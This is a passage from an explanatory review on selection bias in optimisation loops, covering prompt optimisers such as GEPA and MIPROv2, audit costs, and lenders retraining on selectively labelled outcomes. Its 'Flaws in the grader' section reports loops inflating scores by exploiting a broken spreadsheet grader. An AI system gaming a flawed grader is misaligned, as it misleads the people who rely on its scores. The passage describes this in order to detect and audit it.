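A more capable model doesn't remove the problem. Starting from the one-sentence instruction, Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, almost all of it from the first rewrite. Hu and Tang then restarted it from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the loops' average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the other half, so they treat the combined figures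 as exploratory.

The tests also covered two widely used programs for improving instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model study failures and write new instructions, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a list of instructions at the start and searches for the best of them. In both cases, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a larger model wrote the instructions.

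| Program and task | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show that GEPA's validation score is a poor measure of progress when the validation set is small. They don't cast doubt on its published results, which come from separate test sets.

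A larger validation set didn't raise GEPA's true gains, because the comparison held the number of evaluations fixed. With 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 instructions using a 16-item set but only nine using a 256-item set, so it had far more candidates to choose from when its scores were noisier. MIPROv2 compared almost the same instructions with either set, and the larger set doubled its true gain on TREC but required sixteen times as many evaluations. When the number of evaluations is fixed, selecting with a small set can find equally good instructions, but it gives a much worse estimate of how good they are.

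### Three studies in which more checking helped

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied GEPA and a similar program, SkillOpt-Lite, on tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. The programs' own records showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the team ran each version eight more times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. The true quality of the final versions also varied across runs that began with the same version, with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

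Zeng and colleagues then had SkillOpt-Lite average 16 runs per candidate instead of using one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single runs, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored around 80% by luck, and the loop then stalled within four rounds because no later candidate could beat that score. Zeng and colleagues give no standard error for the 3-point improvement, and averaging requires 16 times as many runs to test each candidate.

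In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved the code and text around a model that plans trips. They ran each candidate four times on 48 tasks. After accepting one, they ran it four more times and compared later candidates with the new score. In three rounds, the winner's score fell when re-measured, from 31.6 to 28.2, from 32.7 to 28.8 and from 32.3 to 30.5 out of 100. On 72 held-out tasks, the final versions raised one model's score from 16.4 to 29.7 and a larger model's from 32.3 to 44.2.

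Tian and colleagues adopted this re-measurement after an earlier loop had accepted one lucky candidate and then rejected the next eight. They didn't run matching loops without it, so how much of the gain it caused is unknown. Their rule also allows a drop of up to 2 points, so a series of slightly harmful candidates could gradually lower performance, as in the company's loop. The rule could still work because some changes had effects that were large compared with the noise. The first accepted change raised the smaller model's score by 4.8 points, while the noise in an average of four runs was about 1.2.

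The third study concerns systems that generate their own training tasks and keep every update to the model. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) instead compared each updated model with the current one on fresh questions, and kept the update only if the updated model did better. Across 64 updates from each of three such systems, the share of accepted updates that were harmful fell from 47–77% to 13–16%. They judged harm by the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, which isn't the same as accuracy.

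Yang and colleagues also prove that confirming the winner with fresh questions gives a tighter limit on the chance of passing a harmful candidate. Suppose each harmful candidate has at most a 1% chance of scoring above a positive cut-off. With ten candidates, if the same questions both pick the winner and confirm it, the chance that a harmful one passes can be as high as 10%. With fresh questions, that chance is at most 1%, however many candidates competed.

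These findings mostly address different questions from Hu and Tang's less encouraging results. Yang and colleagues compared their test with having no test, while Hu and Tang compared stricter tests with greedy acceptance, which already rejects many bad changes. Yang and colleagues also measured the drop in harmful updates over single decisions, where Hu and Tang's stricter rules helped too. In full ten-round runs, a version that tested updates this way and also chose between two updates per round scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher in maths than R-Zero, the system it most resembles. It scored about the same as Agent0, the strongest of the older systems, so better acceptance decisions alone had a modest effect.

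The source of the noise also differs. An agent that types commands may succeed on a task once and fail the next time, so repeated runs reveal a lucky score. Hu and Tang's models gave nearly the same answer to the same question every time, but their scores depended on which 16 items happened to be in the selection set. Running those items again would have reproduced a lucky score, so only testing on new items can reveal one.

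The amount of testing per candidate explains much of the remaining difference. Zeng and colleagues did 16 times as much testing on each candidate, and when Hu and Tang made the same increase, from 16 items to 256, they also saw larger true gains on TREC. The rules that failed in Hu and Tang's study were meant to get more information from the same few items. The evidence so far therefore favours measuring more over changing the acceptance rule, at least where the proposer can still produce real improvements. On Banking77, where the smaller model's proposals rarely helped, neither change made much difference.

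### Flaws in the grader

Testing on new items or repeating runs does not reveal an error in the grading itself. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains from selection loops on 12 benchmarks. On one set of spreadsheet tasks, the grading program read every formula as an empty cell. Telling the model to write plain values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and would have raised them about as much on held-out tasks with the same grader.

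Adding a single sentence to the original instruction recovered a median of 90% of the whole loop's gain across 27 combinations of model and benchmark. After the team repaired the flawed graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On a question-answering benchmark, however, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained because GEPA's instructions helped the models find more of the relevant articles.

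A loop can find a grading flaw easily because the flaw rewards the same behaviour on most items, so the gain is large enough to stand out from the noise. If a loop suddenly improves by 20 points, someone should read the accepted change and grade some of the answers by hand.

### What to log, and what an audit costs

The company will need more than a list of accepted changes and their reported gains. For each round it should record:

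- the result on every item for every candidate and the incumbent, including the rejected candidates
- which items the loop used, and whether they had already helped to choose an earlier version
- how many valid candidates there were, since proposers sometimes return fewer than the loop asks for
- evidence that each accepted change actually took effect. Tian and colleagues found that their loop had accepted a change that relied on a missing file and therefore did nothing.

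The starting version should be scored again whenever the latest one is, because the same setup can score differently on different nights. Tian and colleagues saw differences of up to 5 points.

The company can use the item results to estimate how noisy the measured gains are and shrink those gains accordingly. But the results don't show how much luck has built up from reusing the selection set, because that luck affects the incumbent and its descendants together. To measure it, the company needs an audit that scores the starting version and the latest version on items never used for selection.

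Hu and Tang compared these options on 151 loops with 16 selection items. The average true gain in these loops was 6.2 points. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate of the loop's gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
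| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

A 64-item audit takes 128 evaluations because it scores two versions on each item. The loop uses 1,280 evaluations (4 candidates × 16 items × 20 rounds), so the audit adds 10% to the total. The audit removes the average error, but a single estimate is still typically off by almost as much as the loop gains on average.

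The standard error of an audit depends on how often exactly one of the two versions gets an item right. If that happens on 20% of items, then for a small true gain it is about:

√(0.2 ÷ 64) = 0.056, or 5.6 points

Reducing this to 2 points would take 500 items. A 64-item audit can therefore reveal when a reported 25-point gain is really zero, but it can't confirm a 3-point gain.

When a loop already uses 256 selection items, its own scores have a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit. The company would therefore need a larger audit to improve on the loop's scores, even though those scores are 1.8 points too high on average.

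The company must also keep the audit items out of every later decision. If it audits ten finished loops and keeps the one with the best result, the audit items have become a selection set, and the company must audit the chosen loop again on different items.

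## Retraining an evaluator on the outcomes of its own choices

The company's loop changed the instruction from round to round but scored it the same way each time. Lenders, employers and funders often update the evaluator too, by training it on how their earlier choices turned out. The new data come only from candidates that the old evaluator rated highly.

### Which mistakes come to light

If a lender's model overrates an applicant, the lender grants the loan, the applicant defaults, and the default goes into the training data. But the lender refuses applicants the model underrates, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. Retraining therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates.

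Suppose a repaid loan earns $200 and a default loses $800, so lending breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. Applicants come from two groups, A and B, and in both groups 85% would repay. The lender has made 20 loans to each group. By luck, 18 of the borrowers in group A repaid but only 15 in group B. (A group this good does that badly about one time in six.) In each round, 100 people from each group apply, and the lender lends to everyone in a group if at least 80% of its past borrowers repaid. It then adds the new outcomes to its records. On average, this happens:

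| | Group A: repaid | Estimate for A | Group B: repaid | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 of 20 | 90.0% | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| After round 1 | 103 of 120 | 85.8% | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| After round 2 | 188 of 220 | 85.5% | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| After round 3 | 273 of 320 | 85.3% | 15 of 20 | 75% |

After three rounds, the estimate for group A is nearly perfect and the estimate for group B is still 10 points too low. A loan to someone in group B would earn $50 on average, so the lender gives up $5,000 a round, which its accounts don't show. If only 75% of group A would repay, the lender would lose $5,000 in the first round, lower its estimate to 77.5%, and stop lending to that group. Mistakenly rejecting a group therefore costs the lender more here than mistakenly accepting one, because the loss recurs every round.

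Dividing applicants into smaller groups makes such mistakes more common. If the lender had 30 groups like these, with 20 past loans to each, it would shut out about five of them at the start by chance alone.

If a lender accepts at least a few people from a group it underrates, their outcomes can be evidence of the bias. They had to clear a higher bar than other applicants, so they should do better once accepted. Arbuzov simulates an evaluator that favours one of two equally good groups and accepts the top 10% of all candidates. Those accepted from the disfavoured group have a 34% chance of success on average, against 18% for the favoured group. But the averages can also differ without any bias if true quality is distributed differently in the two groups. The lender in our example accepts nobody from group B, so it has no outcomes to compare.

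### When the model changes the applicants

A lender's decisions can also affect who applies later and with what records. Someone who gets a loan and repays it builds up a credit history, while someone the lender refuses does not. Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for models that change the population they make predictions about. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study what happens when the decision-maker also sees only some of the outcomes. Each round has five steps:

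1. The decision-maker publishes a model.
2. The population responds, so the mix of applicants and outcomes depends on the model.
3. The decision-maker sees the records of every applicant.
4. It accepts everyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off.
5. It sees the outcomes of the accepted applicants only, and retrains the model.

In their lending simulation, the response is a change in credit scores, which start between 0 and 100. At the weakest response they test, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gains 12 points if the model forecasts 80%, but only 3 points if it forecasts 20%. Underrating a good applicant therefore also leaves them with a lower credit score than an accurate forecast would, and the next model uses that score to evaluate them.

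The goal in this framework is a stable model, one that fits the population it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Earlier work showed that retraining on complete outcomes converges to a stable model if the following ratio is below 1:

η = population's response to the model × loss's sensitivity to the data ÷ curvature of the loss

Training minimises the loss, a measure of error, and the loss's curvature is how steeply it rises away from the best model. If η is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model.

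This guarantee fails if the decision-maker trains only on accepted cases, and it can fail even when the population doesn't respond. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose every applicant would repay, and the applicants fall into two groups, one with 10% of them and the other with 90%. The model has a single adjustable number, which can't be negative. Raising it from zero raises the repayment forecast for the smaller group and lowers the forecast for the larger group by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone with a forecast of at least 50%.

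If outcomes are known for every applicant, retraining sets the number to zero. The model then forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, which is the best this crude model can do, and the lender accepts them all. But if outcomes are known only for accepted applicants and the number starts above zero, the lender accepts only the 10% group. They all repay, so retraining pushes the number as high as it can go. If the maximum is 3, the model then forecasts a 95% chance of repayment for the 10% group and a 5% chance for the 90% group. Retraining on the accepted applicants' perfect record has therefore lowered the forecast for the 90% group, which the lender was completely wrong to reject.

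### What the proposed method guarantees

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on real outcomes for accepted applicants and a range of possible outcomes for each rejected one. For each rejected applicant, the decision-maker states a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repaying, then trains against roughly the worse of the two.

If the true chances lie within these ranges and η is below 1, the model eventually stays within this distance of the stable model:

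long-run distance ≤ κ ÷ (1 − η)

Here κ is the largest gap that using ranges instead of real outcomes can cause in one round of retraining. For logistic regression, a common type of model, the limit on κ is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting accepted applicants as zero. If the lender rejects 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the average width is 0.4. If it can narrow each range to 10 percentage points, the average falls to 0.04 and the limit is a tenth as large. The theorem guarantees that the model stays nearby, but not that it converges.

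To narrow the ranges, the decision-maker assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Suppose the chance changes by at most 5 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants' records. If accepted applicants with certain records repay 70% of the time, a rejected applicant three units away has a chance between 55% and 85%. The ranges can only narrow as the decision-maker accepts more kinds of applicants, provided that the chance of repaying depends on the records and not on the model.

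The 5 points in this example can't be worked out from the accepted cases alone, because two theories that fit everyone above the cut-off equally well can still differ in their predictions for everyone below it. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts for a cautious figure or accepting some applicants at random. In their simulation, the true limit was 0.15, and the estimated upper limit was 0.46 from 200 random acceptances, 0.29 from 2,000 and 0.21 from 10,000.

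The simulation was based on real credit scores and ran for 400 rounds, with 100,000 applicants in each. The new method came closer than its competitors to the stable model that retraining reaches when all outcomes are known, and its loss was nearly the same as that model's. Training on accepted cases from earlier rounds as well as the latest one hardly improved the results. A doubly robust estimator became wildly inaccurate. This is unsurprising, because its overlap condition requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, and a fixed cut-off gives some applicants none.

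This was a fairly mild test of the problem in group B. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was about 16% to 24%, far below the 50% the lender required, so most of the rejections were right.

The tiny example is a harder test. If the lender knows nothing about the 90% of applicants it rejects, the method forecasts about 47% for them and 53% for the others. These forecasts are much better than 5% and 95%, but 47% is still below the cut-off, so the lender keeps rejecting nine applicants in ten, all of whom would repay. The method limits the harm that missing outcomes do to the model but doesn't collect any of them, so every later round gives the same result.

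### Paying to find hidden errors

To find out whether it is wrong about group B, the lender has to make loans that it expects to lose money on. Researchers call this exploration. Suppose the lender is considering 20 test loans and bases its repayment estimate for group B only on its record of 15 repayments in 20 loans. At that 75% rate, it expects to lose an average of $50 per loan, or $1,000 in total.

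The lender can expect to profit from later loans only if at least 18 of the 20 borrowers repay, which would lift the combined record above 80%. Given what the lender knows, the chance of this is 18%. The estimated repayment rate would then be between 82.5% and 87.5%, for an expected profit of $25 to $75 on each later loan. Averaged over all possible results, the test is worth about $7 for every later applicant from group B, so it recovers its cost after about 140 of them. A single small test can still miss a group worth lending to. If 85% of group B would repay, there is a 35% chance that 16 or fewer of the 20 borrowers will, which would leave the combined record below 80%.

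Making the choices partly random isn't enough if candidates below the cut-off can never be chosen. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about a proposed AI system in which a fast first stage decides which interactions a slower stage carries out. The first stage learns only from interactions that are carried out, so a lottery among candidates above the cut-off gives it no outcomes for those below. The paper therefore recommends randomly auditing rejected candidates or making some random choices from the whole pool.

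How long to keep exploring is a question that Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, answers exactly for a group of applicants with no recorded differences. The lender wants the highest total profit but counts each later applicant a little less than the one before. Let p be the share of past borrowers who repaid, c the break-even rate and γ the discount, such as 0.99. The lender should keep lending as long as this sum is above zero:

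p − c + γ × (p × value after a repayment + (1 − p) × value after a default)

The first part, p − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The rest is the value of being able to decide again after seeing one more outcome. This value is never negative because the lender can always stop. The sum can therefore be positive even when the next loan is expected to lose money.

The best rule is a cut-off on the estimated repayment rate p that starts below the break-even rate c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. With a break-even rate of 80% and a discount of 0.99, the lender should keep lending to a group in which 3 of 4 borrowers have repaid, but stop if 75 of 100 have. Both estimates are 75%, but the one based on four loans could easily be wrong, while after 100 loans there is little left to learn. A rule that never explores uses the 80% cut-off from the start and refuses both groups.

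Wei's rule can still make permanent mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) points out that the lender stops learning about a group when it stops lending to it. A good group that has had enough bad luck stays shut out, because the lender has decided that further tests aren't worth their cost. But Wei proves that if the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policies always leave every group some chance of a loan.

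When there are several groups, Wei runs a separate rule for each, with its own discount. The lender then explores small groups less, because their members arrive less often. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, its next member arrives about 20 applicants later on average. A discount of 0.99 per applicant becomes about 0.83 per member of the group, so the lender has less to gain from learning about them. The rule maximises the lender's profit, so a lender that also cares about fairness would have a reason to explore small groups for longer.

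### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

Exploration is hard to justify when a mistake could hurt someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to fill in some of the missing outcomes without exploration. They assume that when experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the experts are right. A program first learns to predict the experts' decisions. If it gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, they add the case to the training data as though the predicted bad (or uneventful) outcome had happened. For the other cases, they use the observed outcomes, weighted to correct for the missing cases.

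De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome is whether the child is placed outside the home within two years. Adding the staff's judgments made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It helped a lot in a second version of the data, in which the researchers had set the outcomes so that dismissed calls were always harmless. The second result shows that a program can learn from experts who are right, but it doesn't show whether the hotline staff were right.

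A later version addresses the problem that usually only one expert sees each case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) check whether a confident prediction of the experts' decision rests on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. They use the predicted decision as a label only if many experts support it. On the hotline data, this made the model more precise about cases that staff treated as high-risk but that placement outside the home doesn't fully capture, since a family may need help even if nobody removes the child.

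The main objection is that experts can agree and be wrong. If the lender's officers all reject group B, this method would record as defaults the 300 people they turned away in three rounds. The group's recorded repayment rate would fall from 15 of 20 to 15 of 320, or under 5%, when 85% would have repaid. A modest test could correct the lender's original error, which is based on 20 loans, but the method would make that error appear to rest on hundreds of cases.

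Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of defendants who are ineligible for bail, whom every judge would detain. Judges have no choice in these cases, so their decisions don't reflect a prediction about whether the defendant would have come back to court.

The later paper acknowledges that experts may agree because they share mistakes or biases, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. It suggests comparing how the model treats different groups, as a warning sign rather than a test. A small random sample of the cases that experts agree to reject would provide much stronger evidence, where it is ethical to collect one.

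### A team that hires its own replacements

In some organisations, the people chosen in one round become the evaluators in the next. In Arbuzov's model of a self-staffing team, a preference can persist this way even if nobody's judgment gets worse. The team has twelve members of two types. Members leave at random, and 60 people apply for each vacancy. On average, half the applicants are of each type, and the two types are equally good. Each member scores every applicant and adds a fixed bonus for applicants of their own type. The team hires the applicant with the highest average score.

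With six members of each type, the bonuses cancel. If chance produces a majority of seven to five, applicants of the majority type get a small net advantage. If the bonus equals one standard deviation of true quality, the net advantage is a sixth of a standard deviation. This raises the chance that the next place goes to the majority type from 50% to 59.2%, because the best few of 60 applicants are so close in quality that a small advantage often decides between them.

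The majority also loses members more often, since the person leaving belongs to it 7 times in 12 (58.3%). It therefore tends to grow if its chance of winning the place is higher than 58.3%, which requires a bonus above about 0.9 standard deviations. This threshold rises to 1.36 with ten applicants per place and falls to 0.69 with 500.

| Own-type bonus (standard deviations) | Majority of 7 to 5 wins the next place | Teams at 9 to 3 or more uneven after 40 replacements | Median replacements for a 9-to-3 team to return to balance |
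|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 15% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 55.6% | 38% | 22 |
| 1.0 | 59.2% | 65% | 56 |
| 1.5 | 63.6% | 89% | 1,331 |

Lopsided teams become more common even when the preference is well below the threshold of 0.9. No majority is permanent, because the other type always has some chance of winning a place. But with a bonus of 1.5, a team that replaces three people a year would typically take more than 400 years to return to balance.

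Training that weakens the preference helps at every level. A hiring panel with equal numbers of each type removes the majority's advantage, however strong the preference is, because the bonuses cancel again.

All of these figures are calculated from assumed values. Arbuzov notes that nobody has estimated the model's biases from a real panel, and the evidence cited for teams that hire people like themselves is qualitative. The simulated team members also never learn from how earlier hires turned out. To apply the threshold to a real team, someone would first have to measure that team's preference, for example by having members of both types independently score the same applicants.
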